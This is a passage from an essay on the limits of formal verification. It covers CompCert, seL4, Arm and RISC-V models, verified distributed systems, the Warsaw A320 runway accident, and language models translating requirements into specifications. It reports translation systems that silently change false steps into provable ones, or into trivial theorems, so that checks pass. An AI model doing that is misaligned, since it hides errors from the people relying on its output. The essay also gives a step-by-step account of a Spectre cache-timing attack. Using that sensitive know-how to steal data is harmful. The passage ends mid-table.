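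S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and Comp is the compiler, which returns either a compiled program or an error. S ⇓ B means that running S produces behavior B, which describes whether the program stops and which inputs and outputs occur. A program "goes wrong" when it does something that the C language gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array, and CompCert's guarantee does not cover such programs. A compiler that rejects every program would also satisfy the formula. Leroy regards that as a matter of quality, which ordinary testing can settle.

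The same formula would serve for a compiler between any two languages. The definition of the symbol ⇓ for each language ties it to C and the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft when Leroy wrote. Someone has to define what every C construct and every PowerPC instruction does. The C standard leaves some of this open, including the result when a signed addition overflows and the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. Leroy's team had to settle these points in its version of C, called Clight.

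The whole project comes to 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years:

| Content | Share | Approximate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of the compiler | 14% | 5,900 |
| Meaning of the languages | 10% | 4,200 |
| Correctness proof | 76% | 31,900 |

Most of the 10 percent is not specification in the strict sense either. CompCert translates in 14 steps through eight intermediate languages, and the definitions of those languages are intermediate statements. They have 300 to 600 lines each, or at least 2,400 in total, which leaves at most about 1,800 lines, or 4 percent of the text, for Clight and the PowerPC. Clight's definition has 1,100 lines. The Clight and PowerPC definitions also rely on definitions of machine arithmetic and memory, which Leroy counts among 10,000 lines of shared infrastructure.

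Some formal statements in the proofs took some thought to get right, such as the one for the step that assigns registers. A program may use any number of temporary values, but a processor has only a few registers to hold them, so the compiler lets two values share a register when the program never needs both at once. Proving this step correct requires stating how the values before and after it correspond. The proof works when the statement covers only values that the program may still read. The more obvious statement, that every temporary value equals the content of its register, is too strong because it rules out sharing. Finding the right statement took insight into compilers, but no facts about any particular chip.

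Leroy lists four things that users of CompCert still have to trust: the definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parts such as the parser and the assembler, the tools that turned the Rocq text into a working compiler, and Rocq itself. He worries least about Rocq and calls the definitions perhaps the most delicate item. He suggests having experts review the definitions, running them on test programs, and proving that they agree with definitions that other people wrote independently. A proof cannot show that the parser preserves a program's meaning, because the definitions apply only to the structured form that the parser produces, and the program's text has no formal meaning before then.

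One way to depend less on the definition of C is to verify the source program as well. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) points out that safety properties proved about the source code then hold for the compiled code too. If both proofs use the same definition of C, that definition becomes an intermediate statement, as it did in seL4. The remaining specifications are the definition of the processor and the statement of what the source program is supposed to do.

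### Random tests and the PowerPC fault

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports, in a passage that the seL4 project quotes, that every compiler tested except CompCert had errors in its middle part, which transforms the program to make it faster. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find an error that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time. Earlier versions had produced wrong code because of faults in the front end, which Leroy's proof did not cover.

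Yang and colleagues also found a fault in the output of the verified part. Some PowerPC instructions contain a 16-bit memory offset, which can range only from −32,768 to 32,767. For functions that needed a lot of memory, CompCert generated instructions with offsets outside this range. Its definition of the PowerPC set no limit on the offset, so these instructions were valid in the proof even though they do not exist on the chip. The developers had relied on the assembler to reject such offsets, and it did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

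A better prover would not have prevented this fault, because only the definition of the processor could have ruled out those instructions.

### What lines and months leave out

The length of a proof is a reasonable guide to the effort it took. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared nine projects connected with seL4 and found that person-weeks rose in proportion to lines of proof. In the seL4 table, the abstract specification grew by about 1,200 lines per person-month and the two refinement proofs by 1,100 and 1,500, which suggests that a line of specification took about as long to write as a line of proof.

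The Haskell prototype grew by fewer than 240 lines per person-month. Lines of Haskell and Isabelle are not equivalent, and the figure includes testing and documentation. But the kernel team also used the prototype to decide how the kernel would work. Once it existed, writing the C code took only two months, even though it is longer than the prototype.

According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, the executable specification came before the abstract one, so the 4 person-months were spent describing a kernel that others had already largely designed. Counting the prototype as specification would raise the share from 1.5 to 10 percent of the total effort, or from 2.4 to 17 percent without the reusable tools. That would overstate the share, since the prototype also contains algorithms that users never see. The tools row also includes some specification, the formal account of C and its memory,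 but the published figures don't separate it from the software around it.

The length of a specification is also a poor measure of how much its writers had to know. Klein and colleagues compared the length of each seL4 operation's specification with the length of its C code and with a standard measure of the functionality described in the user manual. Specification length correlated strongly with code length (0.92) but only weakly with functionality (0.31). Long specifications seem to reflect implementation detail more than the number of things users can do.

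The same researchers found that, within a project, the length of a proof grows with the square of the number of definitions in the statement it proves. If that held for whole systems, specification would make up a smaller share of larger projects. But they warn that the pattern can't yet be used to predict costs, and a wider study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found it in only about 50.

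The person-months also leave out the time people spent learning enough to write the specification. seL4 belongs to a family of kernels called L4, and its designers could draw on years of experience in deciding which operations a small kernel needs. Someone without that background could not have produced the same 4,900 lines in four months.

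## Where models of hardware and surroundings come from

Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen based the model of Arm instructions that the seL4 team borrowed on their reading of Arm's manual. They then ran 281,307 tests to compare it with real processors, according to Reid's *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (2016). Most environment models are made this way. Somebody writes down what they believe about a chip, a network or a runway, then learns from tests or an accident where they were wrong.

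### Arm's description of its own processors

Arm designs processors and publishes their instruction sets, which define the instructions a chip accepts and what each one does to registers and memory. The manuals for its phone processors and microcontrollers run to more than 6,000 pages and contain over 50,000 lines of pseudocode, which looks like a program but was written for people to read. Alastair Reid and colleagues at Arm spent five years turning this pseudocode into a description a computer could run.

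Correcting grammar and type errors changed about 12 percent of the lines, though few of these errors would have misled a human reader. There were also larger gaps. Some places had a comment where the code should have been, and the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English sentences scattered through the manual.

Once the description ran, the team could test it like a new processor. Arm already had a suite of programs for checking chips, including more than 11,000 for its 64-bit instruction set. One of them failed, and the team traced the failure to a conflict between the manual's pseudocode and its English text. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to agree with the simulator. The instruction set's architects said the pseudocode was right,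 so Arm changed the English, the test and the simulator.

Measuring chips could not have settled that question, because an instruction-set description has two uses. Someone verifying a kernel treats it as part of E, a claim about how chips behave, while someone designing a chip treats it as Φ, the behavior the chip ought to have. When a chip and the description disagree, somebody has to find out what the architects meant.

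In *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016) also checked the designs of eight Arm processors against the instruction set. They used a model checker, a tool that searches all instruction sequences up to some length for one that leaves the wrong values in the registers. It found defects in all eight designs. It took two minutes to find one defect that appeared only after a particular pattern of at least five instructions, which ordinary testing tends to hit late in development, if at all.

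The same work exposed a mistake in how the team read the manual. Arm marks some instructions as "unpredictable", which means a chip may do almost anything when it encounters one. The team had assumed that such an instruction does nothing if it is conditional and its condition is false. When the model checker reported that a processor broke this rule, the architects said they had recently clarified that the instruction is unpredictable whether or not its condition is true. Tests had not caught the error because it is very hard to write a useful test for such an instruction.

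An executable description of a processor gives the result of each instruction, but it doesn't list what must never happen. Reid therefore collected such rules, mainly about security and exceptions, from the English text of the microcontroller manual and wrote them as 61 formal properties. An automatic solver then looked for a processor state from which one step would break a property (Reid, 2017, *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*). The search found 12 bugs in a description that had already passed all the tests the team ran on it. Two were security bugs, and Arm fixed all 12 (Reid, 2017, *Who guards the guards?*).

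People had to work out which side was wrong, as they did when seL4's two specifications disagreed. With the security features switched on, two properties failed for reasons Reid had not yet found, and the solver timed out on seven more.

### The Sail model of RISC-V

RISC-V is an instruction set that any company may use without a license. Its official formal description is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Tools can turn a Sail description into emulators and into definitions for several proof assistants. For *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019) wrote about 5,000 lines of Sail for RISC-V by hand. They translated Arm's description into Sail automatically, and the public version of that translation has 23,000 lines.

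The researchers tested the models by booting operating systems on them. Linux and seL4 both ran on the RISC-V model. An older version of Linux ran on a fuller, unpublished version of the Arm model, but newer versions failed when switching between programs. An expected memory fault apparently did not occur, and the researchers had not determined whether the model or their tools were the cause.

The researchers found other errors in the Arm model while proving that a simpler account of how Arm chips translate memory addresses agrees with the full one. In one place the original failed to reverse the order of some bytes, and in several others it might use a variable before giving it a value. Arm confirmed these errors.

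For RISC-V, the main comparison was with Spike, a simulator that engineers treated as the reference. That makes sense for an instruction set whose designers were still changing it, since the description can come before the chips. But agreement with Spike showed only that two groups had understood the design in the same way.

### Small programs that settled the rules of shared memory

Reid's description left out what happens when several processor cores use the same memory. Suppose that two memory locations, x and y, both hold 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. Reid's description doesn't determine whether both cores can read 0.

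If the four steps happen one at a time, in any order, the cores cannot both read 0. Each core writes before it reads, so the last of the four steps must be a read, and by then both writes have happened. But on ordinary Intel and AMD chips, both cores do sometimes read 0, because each core holds its write in a private buffer and reads before that write is available to the other core.

Researchers call such a program a litmus test. They run it millions of times on a chip and count the outcomes, because the rare ones depend on small timing differences. In the late 2000s Peter Sewell's group at Cambridge and its collaborators used litmus tests to work out rules that Intel and AMD had described only in vague prose. Their first model stayed close to that prose and ruled out an outcome that occurred on an Intel Core 2 processor. In 2009 they published a replacement, x86-TSO, which gives every core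 a write buffer.

Observing an outcome once refutes a model that forbids it. Millions of runs without the outcome are much weaker evidence that the model is correct, since another chip, or the same chip under a different load, may still produce it. Model writers can reduce this risk by allowing behavior they have not observed, as the seL4 team did with its hardware operations, though this can make proofs harder to find.

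Sometimes the error is in the chip. On Arm's Cortex-A9, litmus tests showed that a core reading the same location twice could get the new value first and then the old one. Arm treated this as a processor defect and told programmers how to avoid it, so the rule forbidding it did not change.

RISC-V's designers had a library of 7,251 litmus tests by the time they wrote their memory rules. Armstrong and colleagues ran the tests on the Sail model combined with those rules, and the results matched on all but four. The four mismatches came from a conflict between the memory rules and Spike, in which the researchers had followed Spike.

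### What Spectre and Meltdown left unchanged

Tests can compare a model with a chip only on what somebody decided to record. Nearly all the programs in Arm's suite avoided assumptions about how long an instruction takes, because Arm wants chips of different speeds to run the same software. Instruction-set models also leave out timing. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that used timing to steal data.

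Suppose a program checks that a position i is less than 16 before reading entry i of a 16-entry table. With a standard instruction-set model, anyone can prove that the program never reads past the end of the table. A Spectre attack on it goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the program many times with small values of i, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then passes a huge i that points to a secret byte. The processor starts on the read before it has finished the check.
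3. Suppose the byte is 83, and the program uses it to choose an entry in a second table. The processor fetches entry 83 and keeps a copy in its cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The check fails. The processor discards the results and restores its registers, but the copy stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry in the second table. Entry 83 comes back fastest, which reveals the secret.

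Meltdown worked similarly, but it got past the barrier that keeps ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory. On the affected chips, most of them Intel's, the processor could pass a forbidden value to later instructions before it blocked the access.

The proof about the 16-entry table is still valid. The registers and memory end up exactly as the model predicts, and the model contains no contradiction. But the model has no term for the cache's contents or for the time a read takes, so nobody can state in it that the secret leaks, let alone prove that it doesn't. People had to discover the leak on real machines. Those who studied caches had known for years that timing could leak secrets, and the risk appears in seL4's list of assumptions, but few had expected a processor to leak data through instructions it later cancelled.

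Reid's team had earlier looked for leaks in Arm's new security features for microcontrollers. When an interrupt arrives, these chips save some registers only if the interrupting code turns out to need them. The team traced how data moves through the description to check whether this shortcut was safe. Such analyses uncovered possible attacks that the architects had not considered. But these analyses can follow only the data that the description mentions. In June 2018, researchers reported that many Intel chips could leak registers that an operating system had similarly put off saving, again through canceled instructions.

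### Bugs around verified distributed systems

Programs that run on top of an operating system need an E that covers the system, the disk and the network. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined such assumptions in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several machines. For more than eight months they read the code, wrote tests and ran the systems with a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways the operating system allows, such as duplicating messages or cutting off a write halfway.

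They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system | 11 | The server expected a whole request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
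| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Of the 11 shim-layer bugs, five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Verdi, for instance, periodically saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps lost the data.

Chapar's algorithm assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once. Its shim layer used UDP, a basic internet protocol that may lose or duplicate messages, so a repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one. Chapar's developers suggested making the assumption true by replacing UDP or having machines acknowledge each message. They also suggested changing the formal model to describe a less reliable network, which the algorithm would then have to handle.

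One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from the verified part. When one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function was correct for lists in Rocq, where memory never runs out, much as Bentley's binary search was correct for unbounded integers.

The study covers only three research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. They also looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months of searching, even though protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

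Not all 11 shim-layer bugs came from ignorance of the world. In one, the server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them inside the data, so a client could smuggle in extra commands. Verifying that code would have caught the mistake without any new facts about networks. But the developers could not have learned from any proof that an operating system may deliver a request in pieces.

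### The landing at Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The pilots had landed fast, and the aircraft's software had kept most of the braking systems from working for the first nine seconds.

The software was strict for a good reason. An airliner slows down partly with spoilers, panels on the wings that press it onto its wheels, and with reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forward. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. So the A320's computers used readings from the landing gear to check whether the aircraft was on the ground. They allowed the spoilers to open if both main legs carried at least 6.3 tons each or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The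 reversers required that load on both legs.

The pilots expected a crosswind and leaned the aircraft to the right, so the right leg touched down first, 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. In between, neither condition held, because the left leg carried no load and the wheels on the right skimmed over the water without spinning up. The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the left leg came down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that.

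In the terms of Zave and Jackson, the part of the logic that governs the spoilers looks like this:

- R: the spoilers can open exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- Φ: the software lets the spoilers open exactly when both legs are loaded or the wheels are spinning.
- E: the aircraft is on the runway exactly when both legs are loaded or the wheels are spinning.

R follows from E and Φ in one step, and the software did what Φ required, but E was false for nine seconds. E had been true, or nearly true, on many earlier landings.

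The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the design of the braking systems had affected the crew's actions. Correct software with a better E might not have prevented the accident, since the aircraft was also going too fast for a wet runway. But E clearly omitted the fact that an aircraft can roll along a wet runway on one leg with its wheels barely turning. Engineers could have learned this from pilots or landing trials, though trials are a slow way to check a model. Engineers cannot land an airliner in a storm billions of times, whereas Arm's description ran billions of test instructions.

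### Adding devices and power failures to the model

A recent proof brings much more of a computer's surroundings into the formal model. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, MIT's small Unix-style teaching kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They used the existing Sail model of a RISC-V core, changing it only to fix one bug they found, and built a model of the rest of the computer around it. The complete model has eight cores, shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller that writes to memory by itself and a controller that passes on interrupts.

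Memory in this model is a log of all writes so far. A core may read a location's value from an earlier point in the log, which accounts for writes that haven't reached every core. Power can fail at any moment, which stops all cores. At the next start, memory holds a fresh copy of the kernel, most registers hold arbitrary values, and the disk keeps its contents.

One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The proof also covers boot code and assembly code, which are assumed correct in seL4's proof. AI agents helped write its 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the project took 102 days, including work on the framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich supplied the overall plan and much of the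 design, in prompts about three times as long as their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6.

A wider model adds assumptions. The disk must write each sector, its smallest unit of storage, completely or not at all, even if the power fails. Other cores must see one core's writes in the order it made them. RISC-V allows chips that reorder writes, and the theorem doesn't apply to those chips. The cores must start executing at the address where memory begins on a machine emulated by QEMU. Anyone who wants to run xv6 on a physical board has to check that the board meets all of these assumptions.

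The theorem also does not cover whether one process can learn another's data, so an attack like Spectre would not contradict it. It does not guarantee that the system ever responds, either. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can start xv6 in QEMU, type the command and see the answer.

### Writing a model once and using it many times

One could reply that only a few such models are needed. If experts write down the RISC-V instruction set once, thousands of projects can use the result, so the effort per project is small. A proof-only AI could then receive a finished E from a library without needing any information about its origin.

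For processors the reply is largely right. Arm uses its description for documentation and for testing new features as well as for verification. When Reid and colleagues applied it to five processors, each needed only 1,000 to 4,600 lines of new code to connect the description to the design, though writing those lines took a lot of work with the processor's designers. Shared models also improve with use, since a correction by one user reaches all the others. But the bug that the xv6 project fixed had remained in the Sail model through years of such use.

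The library still needs upkeep because instruction sets change, and RISC-V International (2026) announced version 0.10 of the Sail model in February. Users also have to choose the right entry. Arm's phone processors and microcontrollers share many instructions, but some of these have a definite result on a phone processor and are unpredictable on a microcontroller.

Models of software surroundings have been reused less. Each of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had its own shim layer, with its own assumptions about the network or disk. It seems that projects could share these layers, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend, because UDP loses and duplicates messages for everyone. A model of how an A320's wheels behave on a wet runway seems less likely to be reused by other projects.

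Even with a good shared model, each project has to state how its own system relates to it. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a case where this went wrong. SP1 Hypercube runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. Its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind used Lean to check SP1's handling of 62 instructions against the Sail model. One of these instructions, JALR, adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 left out that second step. If the sum is 1,001, a RISC-V processor should jump to 1,000, but SP1 rejects the jump.

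The Lean proof missed this because the theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by 4. The last binary digit of such a number is already zero, so the missing step makes no difference. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make the assumption provable. The practical harm is probably small, since compilers almost never produce jumps that need the missing step. RISC-V's standard test programs, whose expected answers come from the same Sail model, exposed the fault when someone ran them on SP1.

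## Translating informal requirements into formal specifications

SP1's developers could compare their theorem about JALR with a formal model of RISC-V. Most projects instead start from requirements written in ordinary language by a customer, a manager or a manual writer. These requirements have to be translated into formulas, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it.

### A washing machine in temporal logic

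Suppose the maker of a washing machine writes, "Nobody should get wet opening the machine, so the door stays locked from the start of a wash until the water has drained, and then a green light comes on." A translator first splits this into two requirements, one about the door and one about the light, and a reason for the door requirement.

The translator then chooses a formal vocabulary. Linear temporal logic suits the door because it treats a run of the machine as an endless sequence of moments. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use three of its operators:

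- G p means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- p U q means that q becomes true now or later, and that p is true at every moment before then.

The door requirement needs three symbols, *start*, *locked* and *drained*, and the translator has to link each one to something in the machine. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose *drained* means that the drum contains no water, and the translator writes G(start → (locked U drained)), where the arrow means "if … then". The drum is still dry when a wash starts, so *drained* is already true and the door never has to lock. *Drained* therefore has to mean that the machine has finished pumping out the water from the current wash. *Locked* could mean that the bolt is in place, or only that the program has sent the command to close it. The command is easier to reason about, but the bolt can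 jam and leave the door unlocked even though the command was sent.

Even with the symbols settled, "until" has two readings:

- Must drain: G(start → (locked U drained))
- May never drain: G(start → ((locked U drained) or G locked))

The two formulas agree on every wash in which the water drains. If a sock blocks the pump permanently, the must-drain formula is false whatever the door does. A program can therefore guarantee this formula only if E includes the assumption that the water always drains eventually, G(start → F drained). Suppose the program unlocks the door when the pump signals a permanent failure, so that the owner can take out the laundry. With the must-drain formula and this E, a prover can show that the program is correct, because E rules out every wash in which the pump fails permanently. With the may-never-drain formula, the program is incorrect because it unlocks the door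 while the drum is still full of water.

The last step is to check with the maker, who may not read temporal logic but can say whether the door should stay locked if the pump breaks while the drum is full. A prover can find this case by searching for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The maker might also want something that neither formula describes, such as a hose for draining the drum by hand.

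*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that asks such questions about Java programs. In one example, the requirement is that an element inserted at a valid position in a list will be at that position afterward. Monty writes formulas about lists using methods that read a list without changing it, such as *get* and *size*. One candidate formula wrongly treated the position just past the end of the list as invalid. Two others differed only when the inserted element is *null*, Java's value for "no object", so Monty asks the user about that case and keeps the formula that fits the answer. Among the formulas a small model returned for one set of sentences, Monty raised the share that were correct from 75 to 91.6 percent. These tests replaced the user with software that had access to the right answers, so they did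 not measure how well programmers would answer.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe two other ways to keep people involved. With NASA's FRET, engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that has a fixed formal meaning. With nl2spec, a language model translates ordinary sentences into formulas and lists which words each part came from, so a user can correct one part without rewriting the rest.

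### Requirements lost before translation

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of these steps. They used written descriptions of three robot jobs: delivering coffee, transporting things under a user's guidance and working in a factory. Gemini extracted individual requirements, set aside those that the formal model could not express, and translated the rest into queries for UPPAAL, a tool that estimates probabilities by simulating many runs. A query might be for the probability that the robot arrives within two minutes. The formal model could not detect physical damage, so a requirement not to break anything could not have been translated.

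The researchers listed 71 requirements themselves, and Gemini missed 28 of them (39 percent). It correctly judged whether UPPAAL could check a requirement in 63 of 71 cases. Of its 72 queries, 69 compiled and 56 (78 percent) had the right meaning. At each step, Gemini received the researchers' version of the input instead of its own earlier output, so the errors would add up in a full run.

Gemini therefore lost more when extracting requirements than when writing formulas. It tended to omit prerequisites and failure cases, such as the conditions that keep a robot from repeating a task forever. In the transport job it ignored the robot's battery and the person's fatigue, but it had handled such physical limits in the other two jobs, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the omission. It also added requirements absent from the text, such as a safe following distance. An engineer might welcome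 that suggestion, but someone should check with the customer before adding it to the specification.

These figures are rough, partly because a language model judged the queries that differed from the researchers' versions. It accepted all 25 for the factory but only 3 of 12 for the transport job. Another engineer might also have listed different requirements.

### Compiling and meaning the right thing

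Kleppmann expected some subtleties to get lost when AI agents translate specifications, but he thought the risk was manageable. Mathematics is a favorable test of this because its theorems need no E.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level statements from analysis, topology and algebra textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 could get a draft from a specialized model, look up definitions in Mathlib (Lean's mathematical library) and test its translations in Lean. Of the translations, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent counted as faithful, which meant that two language models each gave them at least 9 out of 10. People checked samples of these judgments and agreed with 96 percent of the acceptances and with 82 percent of the rejections of statements that compiled. A later version of the study uses 227 statements and has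 similar results, with 87.2 percent compiling and 57.7 percent counting as faithful.

Feedback from Lean helped much more with compiling than with meaning. In the later version, it raised the number of GPT-5.2's translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that both judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges' test therefore grew from 9 to 76.

Models trained mainly to write Lean proofs did worst, faithfully translating only 4 to 5 percent of the 400 statements. This is weak evidence about a proof-only AI, because these models often returned a proof, or nothing usable, when the researchers asked for a statement.

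Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt at each of the 227 statements, without tools. About 95 percent of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now acting as the judge, accepted 83 percent of each model's translations. It rejected 54 in total that compiled, but a review by two stronger models classed only 4 of those as translation errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or flawed source statements. The review misses about one error in six, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, translation errors on theorems of this kind now seem uncommon.

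### Dropped assumptions

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but so does the empty set, which has no point where a function could attain a maximum. A literal translation into Lean is therefore false. Mathematicians leave out the word "nonempty" because their readers assume it. In the paper's pilot study, 19 percent of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

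Zhang and colleagues found a formal translation that left out a necessary assumption. The original statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation should have assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Without that assumption the formal statement is false, because Mathlib uses the zero matrix as a placeholder for the inverse of any matrix that has none. The set that contains only the zero matrix then meets both conditions but lacks the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, so even experts can miss this omission.

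Both omissions are errors of logic more than of knowledge. A proof-only AI could refute either statement with a counterexample and then look for the missing assumption, much as it could for Bentley's binary search. It would have no counterexample to alert it to the battery that Gemini left out, because a specification without the battery can be consistent and provable.

### Silent correction

Adding an assumption to a false statement is right only if the author meant it to be there. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a dozen cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices with mismatched sizes. The step would not compile in Lean as written, so the system revised its translation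 until it compiled, which removed the mistake it was supposed to preserve.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction. They collected 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had GPT-5.2 write a subtly false version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute every translation. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the system that translated it had corrected the error.

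They made more false steps by applying simple rules to true ones, such as changing a number. One true step starts with a real number x for which 3ˣ = 5 and concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The false version gives 51. Kimina, a system trained for such translations, correctly made x a real number when translating the true step, but made it a natural number when translating the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuous, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 51, as it would for any other answer. In another example, Qwen Plus made a false equation between two fractions provable by treating them as whole-number divisions, which round both sides down to 0.

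All four systems trained for translation often corrected errors in the text they were translating. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, did this most on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect the cause is the training, which favors statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, corrected errors much less often, but they were instructed not to, which may explain part of the difference.

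More mathematical knowledge would not have helped Kimina, because it used the right kind of number when the step was true. Better logical reasoning could even make the problem worse, since a system that aims for provable statements will find more ways to produce them.

A mistake in an informal requirement may be the most useful thing in it. For example, a customer may want a door to stay locked until the water has drained, but also want a handle that opens it at any time. The customer needs to know that these requirements conflict, because a translator that quietly weakens one of them makes a decision that belongs to the customer.

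### A familiar specification in place of the right one

Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, which use a protocol called Raft to agree on changes. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its possible states and steps. Claude's specification passed the syntax check and ran in TLA+'s model checker, but it was the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about Etcd.

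The researchers built a benchmark to tell the two apart. Cheng et al. (2026), in *SysMoBench*, cover eleven systems, from simple locks in an operating system to Etcd and ZooKeeper, a service that helps groups of servers coordinate. A model receives the source code and writes a TLA+ specification, which then goes through four tests:

1. Does it have valid syntax?
2. Does it run in the model checker?
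3. Does it conform to the code? The researchers run the real system, record its state before and after each step, and check whether the specification allows that step.
4. Does it satisfy properties that the system should have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock?

According to SIGOPS, leading models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but averaged only about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on the properties.

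Claude Sonnet's specification of how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, for example, did not match the code. In the code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Sonnet's specification added every vote to a growing set, as many textbook examples do, so it could reach states that ZooKeeper never enters. It also did not allow a server to process a message from a later round. ZooKeeper's servers do this in every election, after moving to the later round.

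The source code that Sonnet had received contained the correct details about ZooKeeper, but its knowledge of the textbooks interfered. A proof-only AI would have no Raft paper to recall. If it also had a formal account of the programming language, it might even do this task well, since it could prove that the code refines its specification. But that specification would describe only what Etcd does, not what it ought to do.

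The benchmark may exaggerate how often models recite known specifications. muratbuffalo (2026) points out in *SysMoBench* that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on the same problem of reaching agreement or electing a leader, which already has famous specifications. Agents also do much better than models that answer without tools. SIGOPS reports that Specula, a TLA+ agent its authors are developing, gets full scores for conformance and properties on the current tasks. A full conformance score means that the specification allows every step the researchers recorded, but the recordings can miss parts of the code. One run never exercised one of the operations on a lock.

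### Conclusions that demand too little

Changing the order of quantifiers can make a theorem trivial. The theorem about maxima states that there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. One translation in *The Faithfulness Gap* states instead that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function because x can be y itself. Cornish and colleagues found a plainer case, in which GPT-5.2 translated a false claim that a line segment is 12 units long into the theorem 12 = 12. These are also errors of logic, but they don't cause a proof to fail.

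The same thing can happen with specifications of programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 903 give wrong answers. Three models received each contest task together with a program, without being told whether the program was correct. They wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for C programs, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against them. When the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

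| Specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and verification fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
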